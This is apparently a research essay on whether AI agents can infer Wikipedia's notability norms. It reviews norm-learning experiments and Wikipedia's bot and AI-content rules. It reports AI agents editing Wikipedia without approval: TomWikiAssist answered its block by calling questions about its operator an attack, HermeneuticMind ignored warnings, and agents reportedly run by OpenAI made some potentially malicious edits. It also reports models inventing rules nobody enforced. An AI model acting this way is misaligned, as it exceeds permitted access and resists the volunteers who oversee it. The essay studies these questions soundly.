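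The most encouraging result for Wikipedia is about detecting vandalism. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves the policy passages most relevant to a text. One agent then argues that the text breaks the policy, another defends the text, and after two rounds a third decides. The researchers designed the system to check the safety of AI systems' answers, but they could swap in Wikipedia's vandalism policy without further training. On 100 edits from a 2010 collection, half of them vandalism, the system was right 90% of the time.

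The debate may have contributed little to the score. The underlying model scored 86% as a single judge, and a difference of four edits in a hundred could easily be chance. A model that OpenAI designed to follow whatever policy a developer supplies also scored 90%. Vandalism is also much easier to recognise than a lack of notability. One of the edits added "or the pawn is the weak person in a game of chess", which most people would object to without having read any policy.

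Nobody appears to have repeated the neutrality detection test on current models, which would probably do better. More recent work tends to use models as judges. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several models rate the neutrality of the two encyclopedias under a definition based on Wikipedia's policy, using models with different political leanings to reduce shared bias. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) used a model to decide whether rewrites had fixed a violation. The models' judgments don't show whether Wikipedia's editors would agree.

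### Rules compared with past decisions

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) separated the effect of written rules from that of past decisions. It tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice from a fixed list, with a probability, instead of writing an answer. Some tests gave the models only the rules, while others added the five most similar past cases and the moderators' decisions on them.

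| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Kachwala and colleagues' test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Past cases helped Jev a great deal. But when Jev already had the past cases and the names of the rules they involved, adding the text of those rules did not improve its accuracy, which went from 72.5% to 71.1% in the large subreddits and stayed within 0.1 points in the other two tests. The 72.5% is higher than the figures in the table partly because Jev had fewer rules to choose from. When Mazzoni and Failla replaced the names of the hate-speech policy's 41 categories with arbitrary codes, Jev did slightly better, so it could match a new case to old ones without any description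 of the rule.

Ashkinaze and colleagues saw no such benefit from their examples, perhaps because they chose them at random within a topic. A random example mostly shows a model what an answer looks like and how often each answer is right, whereas a decision on a very similar case can show where the threshold is. This explanation needs a direct test, because the two studies also used different models and tasks. Laya's results also show that some models make little use of even well-chosen cases.

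Training on past decisions is another way to supply the same information. Samory and Pamfile (2026), in *Asking for It*, trained models on moderation decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site, and gave them the community's full rules each time. These models did better than earlier systems and worked on communities and rules that were not in the training data. Written rules may therefore be more useful to a model that has learned from decisions how moderators apply them. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned on editors' neutrality decisions have generally performed well, but advises caution about assuming that general-purpose models can judge neutrality.

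Past decisions probably help because they contain information the rules leave out. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) used removed content to build tables of words and phrases associated with removal in each subreddit. The tables performed about as well as neural moderation models. They also showed that communities that apparently shared a norm enforced it differently, for example by tolerating different language.

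### Are the labels too inconsistent?

One could argue that nobody could score much higher on these tests, because the people who supplied the answers disagree. In the neutrality test, each label came from one editor at one moment, and the models didn't see the rest of the article. The test also counted an editor's replacement as neutral even if it left other biased words in place.

Some of this noise is measurable. In the collection's own validation, 94.4% of the changes marked as fixing bias actually did. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that errors on this scale would change the measured accuracy by less than a percentage point. But their estimate doesn't show whether a second editor would have agreed with the first.

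Disagreement among editors would have to be extreme to explain the whole result. Suppose a model always gave the answer that most editors would give, and still matched only 64% of individual editors' labels. If every passage were equally contentious, two editors would agree only 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²), close to the 50% expected by chance, and there would hardly be a shared norm to learn. More likely, disagreement accounts for part of the gap and the models' mistakes for the rest. A panel of editors could settle this by labelling the same passages independently.

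In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators, including automated ones, took conflicting actions in about one case in seven. Even if the final decision in each of those cases were a coin toss, a model that got all the others right would be about 93% accurate overall.

Alipour and colleagues also gave six models the rules and asked whether moderators had approved or removed each comment. The best, Llama 70B, had an average F1 of 0.51 on cases that human moderators had disputed. It scored only 0.61 on undisputed cases, so its score would still have been low without the disputed ones. The comparison is imperfect because "undisputed" may mean only that a single moderator looked at the comment.

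Missing information may matter as much as disagreement. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were included because moderators had put a whole conversation under review. A model that sees only the comment and the rules can't tell when something elsewhere in the thread led to the comment's removal.

### From neutrality to notability

The accuracy figures for neutrality don't apply to notability, which is a different norm. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose a part of the neutrality policy that a reader can apply to a passage without outside information. Notability depends on sources that may not be in the article, and a badly written page can have a notable subject. An agent that judged notability by tone, as the models judged neutrality by emotive words, would delete many articles that should be kept.

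Notability could be harder for models than neutrality, because they would have to find the sources and work out who paid for them. But parts of it could be easier. Whether a company wrote its own profile is a factual question, and the pages on villages or navy ships give fairly definite answers. A current model with good search tools and the right page in its prompt might handle those cases well. The neutrality results are more relevant to the vague part of the guideline, where an editor has found three paragraphs in a regional paper and has to decide whether that is enough.

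For cases like that, adding the guideline to the prompt would probably change little, since models have very likely seen it in training and it doesn't define "significant". Adding similar past discussions is more promising, particularly because they include editors' reasons, unlike the Reddit cases in Mazzoni and Failla's test, which gave none.

The finding most likely to recur is that GPT-3.5 and Mistral lean in opposite directions. If models also differ in how much coverage they treat as significant, two people could give their agents the same guideline and instructions, and one agent would behave like a deletionist and the other like an inclusionist. Both agents could cite the same sentence to support their votes, and neither person would have chosen how much coverage their agent requires.

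## Agents that must infer a norm from behaviour and sanctions

Where the written rules are vague, an agent has to work out the norm from what members of the community do and how they react to one another. Several groups of researchers have tested whether AI agents can do this, though not on Wikipedia. They built small artificial communities with a norm that they chose and hid from the agent, so they knew exactly what it had to learn.

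### Normative competence and silly rules

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and two colleagues explain normative competence in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A normatively competent agent can notice a sanction, attribute it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjust what it does next.

Any of these steps can go wrong on Wikipedia. An editor may never learn that a closer disregarded their vote. A newcomer whose article disappears may mistake the reason. Someone may also understand a norm and ignore it, like the newcomer who rejected the rule about planned films. Hadfield and colleagues would call that a lack of compliance, which they distinguish from competence.

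They argue that AI agents will need this ability because nobody can write instructions for every situation. Laws and norms don't cover every situation either, since they are general and keep changing. Large communities therefore set up institutions, such as courts, to settle what is acceptable. In a community without one, an outsider can only watch which behaviour members punish. Wikipedia is somewhere in between, because Articles for Deletion (AfD) works rather like a court that publishes its decisions, but editors have never fully written down the threshold behind them.

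Normative competence is hard to test with familiar norms. A model that joins the back of a queue may have inferred the norm from others' behaviour or learned it in training. Experimenters therefore use "silly rules", which are arbitrary and matter only because the community enforces them, such as a rule that everyone must leave a café by the left door. The café is invented, so a model can't have learned its rule in training. Real communities have many similar rules, including dress codes and forms of greeting.

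Silly rules also have no underlying reason that an agent could use to predict them. An agent that understood why editors want independent sources could make a good guess about a kind of source it had never seen, but it couldn't work out by reasoning that it should use the left door. A low score on silly rules may therefore underestimate how well an agent would learn notability. On the other hand, most silly rules can be stated in one short sentence, and nobody has managed to define "significant coverage" that briefly.

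### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community on a grid. At each step, the newcomer can move one square in any of four directions or wait. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. Six to ten agents share the grid, and all but the newcomer follow simple scripts.

Each community has one of 50 hidden norms. Some concern places, such as which door to use. Others concern timing (move only on even-numbered turns), queues (stand in a zigzag) or the sharing of space (no more than two agents in a marked zone). An agent can physically break any norm, but doing so marks it with a red cross for one step. The newcomer gains 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the points from both goals.

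In the test, the newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café, where at least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm and so attracts sanctions. After every step, the model records its best guess about the norm and its confidence in that guess. Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and run six new episodes, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route in each episode breaks the norm, and the newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a violation.

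| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. The larger models rarely had trouble with the task itself, and Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not learning it. The models applied what they did learn to new settings quite well.

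For the human figure, Li and colleagues kept only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If everybody had a 41% chance of mastering any given norm, at least one of four people would master it about 88% of the time. The average participant may therefore have done no better than the leading models. The figure does show that people can solve the tasks, which is all Li and colleagues wanted to show.

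The ranking of the top two models could also change with a different mix of norms. Opus 5 did much better on queues (67% success against 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol), but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on sharing space and seats (48% against 30%).

A search found no published results on this test for any newer model. Newer models would probably do better, since scores rose steeply from the small models to the large ones.

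Li and colleagues also trained a more traditional program by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. Its best version succeeded in only 12.7% of café episodes. It waited on more than half of its steps and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of episodes. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the same program reached nearly all its goals but ignored the norms. In the same way, an agent on Wikipedia could easily learn not to vote if its developers punished every unsuccessful vote severely enough.

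### Learning from other people's mistakes

Li and colleagues tracked how each model's written guess at the norm changed as evidence came in. The guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after another agent's violations, and hardly at all after other agents behaved correctly.

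In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It kept this guess from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 moves that would have broken the rule, none of which received a red cross. Every real violation gets a red cross, so one such move was enough to disprove the guess. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped it only after receiving a sanction itself.

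Part of this weakness may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. The prompt described the newcomer's own violations in words, and the model's memory kept a record of them, while other agents' violations appeared only as a red cross in the picture and weren't stored. The memory also covered just the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier violations by the newcomer. A model with a written log of everybody's sanctions might learn much more from them. But a lack of memory can't fully explain the case of the 173 moves, because they came at about three per step, so the model nearly always had a fresh counterexample in view.

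The models also added rules of their own. When Li and colleagues broke Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% had no basis in the norm. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 correctly described where to stand, then added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. Yet it had the highest success rate. Needless rules did little harm in this setting, because an agent loses 0.1 points for an extra step and as much for a violation as for 200 extra steps. An invented requirement would do far more harm at AfD, since an agent that required, say, coverage in a national newspaper for every subject would vote to delete good articles.

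### Fine-tuning for normative competence

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, with about 4 billion parameters, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained one version to choose permitted moves, another to judge whether somebody else's move broke the norm, and a third to do both. The third version's success rate rose from 0 to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes).

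The version that only practised judging went from 53% to 80% accuracy at spotting violations, where guessing would give about 50%, but it didn't succeed in a single episode. Similarly, a program that predicts deletion outcomes well could be a poor participant in the discussions. Even after training, the models hardly revised their guesses in response to other agents' behaviour. A larger model might gain more, since the model trained here was far weaker than the leading models to begin with.

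### Earning a place in a debate

The setting in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) is closer to AfD because its agents argue in words. Three language models discuss 50 difficult exam questions, one after another. Two of them know a hidden norm, such as including a check mark in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". They share their reasoning with the third model, the newcomer, if its last message followed the norm. Otherwise, it receives only "No response." The researchers tried 48 such norms.

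The newcomer has a good reason to learn the norm, because its answers improve when it can read the others' reasoning. It only observes at first, then takes part more and more as the questions go on.

Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer a record of its last ten discussions, but it almost never followed the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. However, the newcomer was never told that a norm might exist, only to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others wouldn't engage. In NormGym, by contrast, the model is told what the red crosses mean and asked to infer the norm. Anyone who sends an agent to Wikipedia can tell it that the community has unwritten standards, so this particular failure should be easy to avoid.

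Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that rewrote the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They called this component a normative module and tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites each message to match the style of past discussions.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in words, then applies the description.
- **Contrastive** compares accepted messages with those that met refusal.
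- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.

All four methods could help, but the results depended heavily on the model and the norm. Messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized Google model, and about 35% of the time with two smaller models. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% with one model to 63% with another. Direct Edit, which never states the norm, did best overall at 61%.

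Some of these failures had little to do with learning. Modules included a check mark 79% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time, and a model could have learned the second rule and still miscounted. Other results are harder to explain. With one small model, Direct Edit opened messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but did so less than 2% of the time when the required word was "zorbax". An agent whose performance varies this much between two nearly identical rules hasn't learned a general method for picking up norms.

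### Copying what nobody enforces

Over-imitation means copying a community's unenforced habits along with the norm it enforces. To test for it, Wynn and colleagues gave individual debaters their own habits, such as adding a star to every message. The newcomer would lose nothing by leaving these habits out.

The modules copied the habits anyway, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of it also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish", and gave each element a purpose in the layout of the message. Designs that took refusals into account still copied the habits, but somewhat less.

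Children also over-imitate, and psychologists think they often do so because they take an adult's pointless action for a social rule. An experiment by Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copied fewer such actions when copying had a downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore made imitation a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Task accuracy and norm-following then fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and both dropped by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. The models seem to have used so many words on the habits that they had too few left for the norm and the answer. Some of the long-winded habits, such as numbered steps of reasoning, are also how language models usually write, so a few of these cases may not have been imitation.

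Li and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. They took eight norms on which it had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra, unenforced habit, such as waiting after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which were about forbidden doors. In one of these, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

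The two results look contradictory, though the teams share two authors, including Hadfield. The most obvious difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than any model reported in the copying tests. The instructions also differed. Direct Edit's prompt asks for a message "consistent with the communication patterns observed", which is a request to imitate. The prompts in the other three designs ask for the norm, so this difference can't explain their results.

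The teams also defined failure differently. Wynn and colleagues counted copying any habit as a failure, while Li and colleagues counted only breaking the norm or missing a goal. If GPT-5.6 Sol had copied the habit of waiting after every move, it would have arrived later but still received full marks. Li and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a strong model can usually find the norm despite a distracting habit, but not that the model avoided copying the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol had also already mastered the eight norms, and Opus 5 invented many rules, which suggests that strong models can read too much into what they see.

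Running GPT-5.6 Sol through the debate experiment would help considerably to settle this. Until then, it is reasonable to expect a strong agent at AfD to learn the main standard along with some of the regulars' habits. Copying their shorthand would be fairly harmless, unlike copying a regular's personal view that local newspapers never count.

### Working out a norm with Bayes' rule

The learner in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) doesn't use a language model. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms and updates the probability it assigns to each whenever another agent acts. It assumes that the other agents pursue their own interests but share a set of norms, so a norm may explain why an agent passes up something it would obviously like.

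The update uses Bayes' rule:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

The learner finds P(action | norm) by planning from the other agent's point of view. It calculates a value Q for each possible action and assumes the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). If a norm forbids an action, the penalty for breaking the norm lowers that action's Q.

Suppose the learner gives a 5% chance that the norm "don't take apples from other agents' land" is in force. A hungry agent walks past its neighbour's apple tree. If taking an apple is worth 1.39 more to the agent than leaving it, the formula gives an 80% chance that it will take one. If the norm is in force and breaking it reduces that value by 3.58, the chance falls to 10%. The agent leaves the apple, which had a 90% chance of happening under the norm and a 20% chance without it, so the odds in favour of the norm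 rise by a factor of 4.5.

The learner's confidence then rises from 5% to 19%. If three more agents resist the same temptation, confidence rises to 52%, then 83%, then 96%. If a fifth agent takes an apple, the odds fall by a factor of eight and confidence drops to 73%. The learner would gain almost no information from an agent that wasn't hungry, because that agent would have left the apple whether or not there was a norm.

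The learner in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation needs no sanctions. It learns mostly from good behaviour, which the language models in NormGym barely used. It watched three experienced agents who followed five norms about apples, land and a polluted river, and it learned most of the norms within 300 steps. Earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions of steps.

However, it also learned many norms that didn't exist. At the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. With five real norms, that is about four real ones out of roughly thirteen accepted. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody could have moved then. It also counted overlapping rules separately, because it updated each norm's probability as if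 no other norm existed.

The learner made the opposite mistake with a norm that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but often failed because they had to chase them around the map. After 300 steps, the learner was only 40% confident that this norm existed. If enough Wikipedia editors nominated articles for deletion without first looking for sources, a similar learner might conclude that they needn't look.

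Any learner that sees only what people do, whether or not it is a language model, will therefore sometimes over-imitate by mistaking a coincidence for a rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out to study observation alone, but their method could treat a sanction as further evidence.

The method would be difficult to apply to notability because somebody has to write the list of possible norms first. The paper suggests that language models could help by turning ordinary language into candidate rules. A language model might propose "two long newspaper features are enough", and the calculation would then track how well each proposal fitted the discussions. The combination is appealing because it would force the agent to count evidence like the 173 moves that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored.

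### Norms among the agents themselves

Groups of agents can also develop norms that nobody gave them. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together without any experienced agents, the learners tried out possible norms, watched one another and gradually converged on a shared set. Many of these norms were useless. In another experiment, newcomers regularly replaced older agents. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group eventually forgot duties that applied only to certain roles, partly because there were so few agents to learn them from.

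Convergence alone doesn't prove that a norm exists, since agents may just be copying one another. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to tell the difference by having twelve language-model agents play a game in groups of four. Each agent could put up to ten tokens into a shared fund, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. Contributing a token therefore left an agent 0.6 tokens worse off but benefited the group. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what others typically gave and what would be socially acceptable.

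The agents came to agree on both questions, but more closely on what others did than on what anyone should do. Answering the questions also raised contributions in all four models, because the answers went into the next round's prompt. Agents who had given less than their partners corrected themselves more when the group could discuss contributions than when members could only choose better partners. That fits the experience of the newcomer at AfD who improved an article on a fiddler after getting specific advice. But the models were small and old by 2026 standards, and the right direction is obvious in a token game but not in notability decisions.

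In the largest study, *MoltNet*, which took place outside the laboratory, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of posts by about 148,000 AI agents on MoltBook, a Reddit-like discussion site for agents. They grouped similar posts in 189 of its communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. The model found at least one group that did in 68.8% of the communities. These norms were recurring patterns in posts, and members did not necessarily enforce them.

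Some evidence suggests that agents on MoltBook enforce norms. In February 2026, agents flooded the site with automated posts from a token-trading scheme, which made up 96% of all posts on one day. In communities that had nothing to do with trading, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood, about a third of which were complaints. One agent protested that there were "zero actual conversations". These complaints are sanctions in a weak sense. But nearly two thirds of all posts on the site received no comments, so many complaints may have had no readers. Human writing about spam is also common in the agents' training data, and they may have been repeating it.

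### From silly rules to deletion discussions

In NormGym, the sanction comes one step after the violation, so there is little doubt about its cause. At AfD, a discussion lasts at least a week, and editors may nominate an article years after somebody wrote it. An agent that learned from one discussion at a time would need almost four years to collect 200 results. It could join many at once, but volunteers would then have to deal with all its early mistakes.

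Sanctions on Wikipedia are also much less reliable. Every violation in NormGym gets a red cross, so an unmarked move is proof that the move is allowed. Suppose Wikipedia's editors have a 10% chance of catching a bad article each year. One article's survival for a year is then very weak evidence that its subject is acceptable. The survival of 173 similar articles would be overwhelming evidence if editors checked each one independently, but editors may have neglected the whole category, and then 173 survivors are little better evidence than one. An agent on Wikipedia would therefore often be right to ignore the absence of a sanction, although GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong to do so in the café.

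Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms, but deletionists and inclusionists don't. If only 60% of the agents in the apple example accept the norm, seeing one of them take an apple should cut the odds that the norm exists by about half, not by a factor of eight. A learner that assumed full agreement would overreact to every dissenter. It should estimate how many members hold the norm and how strongly, rather than just whether the norm exists.

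The great advantage of AfD is that editors give reasons, although these are often brief or missing. Neither experiment offers anything comparable, since a red cross or "No response." comes without an explanation. When a voter writes that both newspaper articles copy the company's press release, the agent can largely see from the comment what the sanction is for. Language models ought to be good at using such reasons.

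A developer who wanted an agent to learn without bothering Wikipedia's editors would naturally start with the archive of old deletion discussions. The archive records only what happened to others, which is the kind of evidence the models in NormGym used least. This weakness may shrink when the sanctions are written arguments instead of marks in a picture. Researchers could test this by inventing an encyclopedia with a hidden inclusion standard and giving an agent an archive of its deletion discussions, including reasons, dissent and a few bad decisions. If the agent then judged new articles correctly, it would have learned the standard from other people's mistakes. If it succeeded only after its own nominations had failed, an agent learning this way on Wikipedia would take up editors' time with its failed nominations.

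## What Wikipedia allows AI agents to do

An agent can get replies to its own arguments only if editors let it take part in their discussions. The English Wikipedia limits this through a recent guideline on text written by language models and a much older policy on automated editing.

### The ban on generated article text

In November 2025, editors adopted a short guideline against using language models to create new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the guideline didn't cover generated text in existing articles and that many editors regarded it as a placeholder. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that a growing number of complaints involving language models then overwhelmed editors.

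On 20 March 2026, a broader rule replaced the earlier one. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may not use a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. They may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias. An early version of the first exception allowed "refinements", but the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), a week after the vote, allows only "basic copyedits".

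Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. About twice as many editors had taken sides over secondary schools in 2017. *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force in late October.

The guideline sets no specific penalty, and editors need more evidence than a suspicious writing style to sanction anyone. Repeated misuse can count as disruptive editing, which can lead to a suspension or a permanent ban, with a right of appeal (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

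An agent that looks for sources or votes at Articles for Deletion (AfD) doesn't write article text, so this guideline barely affects it. But *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025 from the training organisation Wiki Education, reports that the English Wikipedia also prohibits generative AI in talk-page discussions. AfD debates have their own pages, but they are much like talk-page discussions, and editors would probably object to generated arguments there too.

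### Approval for bots

Wikipedia's older bot policy is a bigger obstacle. A May 2024 version covers programs that edit without further human decisions. An operator must get approval for each task before the bot makes any logged action. To get approval, the operator describes the task, shows that the community wants it done and answers questions. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, chosen by the community to supervise bots, then usually allow a short monitored trial before they decide. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval.

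A bot's operator must be an editor in good standing with experience of the task, and must repair any damage the bot causes. The bot's account should not answer messages about the bot, so an approved agent would need its operator to pass on questions and write the replies.

Under the policy, unsupervised bots also shouldn't make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. Whether three paragraphs in a regional paper are "significant coverage" depends far more on context than spelling does. The policy allows exceptions, such as reverting vandalism, when the community accepts a certain rate of mistakes. ClueBot NG, which uses a neural network to detect vandalism, has worked on Wikipedia since 2010. For notability, even measuring the rate of mistakes would be hard, because editors disagree about the right decision in close cases.

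Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a program that makes its own decisions is a bot even if it edits at a human pace. Some editors worry that an agent can avoid the bot rules by working this slowly, but it is harder to notice such an agent than to decide whether the rules apply to it.

### Agents that edited without approval

TomWikiAssist, an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026 and created several articles. It openly declared itself an agent, but only after editors had become suspicious. Its operator, the chief technology officer of a financial firm, thought that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could help add them, according to Gizmodo.

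According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new pages recognised the writing as a language model's and flagged it on 6 March. The agent acknowledged that it was an AI agent and posted a notice on its user page taking responsibility for checking everything it added. An editor blocked the account. The reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), was that it had created articles without approval.

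Within about a week, the agent posted on its talk page again to answer a question from the editor who had blocked it. Another editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding. The string had worked before but failed this time, and the agent responded with a complaint about that editor's conduct. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and argued that asking who operated it was an attack on a private person. Since it couldn't post on the administrators' noticeboard, it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing the complaint there. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

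On a blog, the agent called the block fair but portrayed the editors as hostile. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another passage, in which the agent protested, "The edits cited verifiable sources."

The agent could find relevant rules and cite them by their shortcuts. It said the editor had also called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot, so its complaint had some basis in the written policy. But it misjudged how the rules would apply to an unapproved account. Editors trying to find out who is responsible for a bot won't regard the question as a personal attack. The agent's defence of its sources was also irrelevant, because an unapproved bot isn't allowed to create articles even if every citation is perfect. This is only one case, and the operator may have prompted some of the agent's posts.

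On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It did not defend itself, and editors blocked it too.

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a larger incident, in which agents it believes OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in sandbox areas that ordinary readers don't see, but the Foundation considered a few of them potentially malicious. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports the Foundation's complaint that volunteers and security staff have to detect and undo such activity. The bot policy permits a very small number of test edits in sandboxes without approval,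 so some of the edits might have been acceptable if a responsible operator had made them openly.

### Editors who use language models

*LLMs in Wikipedia* reports interviews, conducted before the March 2026 ban, with 16 editors who had used language models in their work. Experience made a large difference. Established editors used the models to take on a wider range of tasks, knew how to correct the output, and generally got a good response from others. One editor with over 2,000 edits thought a model was better at searching than they were.

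New editors used the models to make up for what they didn't know, and other editors often rejected the results. A newcomer who writes a paragraph from two newspaper articles learns something about both sources. A newcomer who uses a model starts with a fluent paragraph and has to judge whether its sources are sound and its tone is neutral, a skill that normally takes months of practice to learn.

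The evidence for this is thin. Of the 15 people who gave an edit count, only four reported fewer than 1,000 edits. The researchers also didn't compare them with newcomers who worked without a model, many of whom also have their edits rejected. Still, the explanation is convincing, and it applies equally to someone who runs an agent. A person who can't yet judge notability can't catch an agent's mistakes about it, which is a good reason for the bot policy to require experienced operators.

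### Predicting in private

An agent can forecast the outcomes of deletion discussions without editing Wikipedia, so its developer needs no approval. At the 2021 rate, it would read about 60 new discussions a day, which puts a negligible load on Wikipedia's servers and takes no volunteer time.

The agent would see the outcome of every discussion and the reasons editors gave one another, but nobody would comment on its own reasons. For example, it might predict deletion because it mistook a good newspaper for a blog. If editors deleted the article as an advertisement, the prediction would count as correct, and nobody would point out the mistake.

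Private forecasts also add nothing to the record that later models learn from. If forecasts were published during a discussion, editors who saw a 90% forecast of deletion might not look for sources, which would make deletion more likely. The developer could avoid this by publishing forecasts only after the discussion closes, for example on the operator's own Wikipedia user pages, where automated edits don't normally need approval.

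### Finding sources for editors

Wikipedia's leaders are more open to agents that assist editors. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) reports that the Foundation has decided to use AI to support editors and readers, not to generate content. In *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales suggests that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but he rules out direct editing because "you can't really trust it enough". Editors already have tools that grade articles, recommend pages to work on and write edit summaries, but none of the tools listed in *LLMs in Wikipedia* assesses notability.

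For a nominated article, an agent could list possible sources with the relevant passage from each. An editor would check them and post about any useful ones in their own words. If editors also explained their judgment of each source to the agent, with comments such as "this is a reprinted press release" or "two paragraphs isn't enough", it would learn much more about the notability threshold than it would from a single verdict on the whole article.

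But checking the sources takes time. Suppose the agent lists five sources for each article and an editor needs four minutes to check each source. That adds up to 20 minutes per article, or about 7,300 hours a year for all 22,000 discussions. The lists would save editors time overall if they replaced more than 20 minutes of searching per article, but not if most of the sources were useless. Invented sources would be worse, because an editor may spend a long time looking for something that doesn't exist. Wiki Education already checks new editors' work for invented citations.

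The agent's findings would affect outcomes only through the votes of people who had read them. This is fairly safe, but the agent's searches could still skew those outcomes. It would find more coverage of subjects that get written about online, so more of those articles would survive, and a model later trained on the outcomes would learn to treat such subjects as more notable. An empty list could also mislead voters into thinking that no sources exist. The agent should report where it searched, so that an editor with access to a library knows what is left to check.

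### Nominating and voting

An agent that nominated articles or voted would get the most useful feedback, because editors would respond to its own arguments. The models in Li and colleagues' café also learned most from their own violations.

Learning this way would take up volunteers' time. An average discussion has 4.3 votes, so at 15 minutes each for the voters and the closer, one nomination takes about 80 minutes of volunteer time. An agent that made 20 nominations a day would use nearly 27 hours of volunteer time daily and increase the number of discussions by a third.

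A vote takes less time to read but can affect the outcome more. Closers almost never overrule a Delete majority of two, so two agents could turn an evenly split discussion into a near-certain deletion. If both ran on the same model, they would probably make the same mistakes, and their two votes would be worth little more than one. The bot policy treats a bot as an alternative account of its operator, so an operator who voted alongside the bot would in effect be voting twice.

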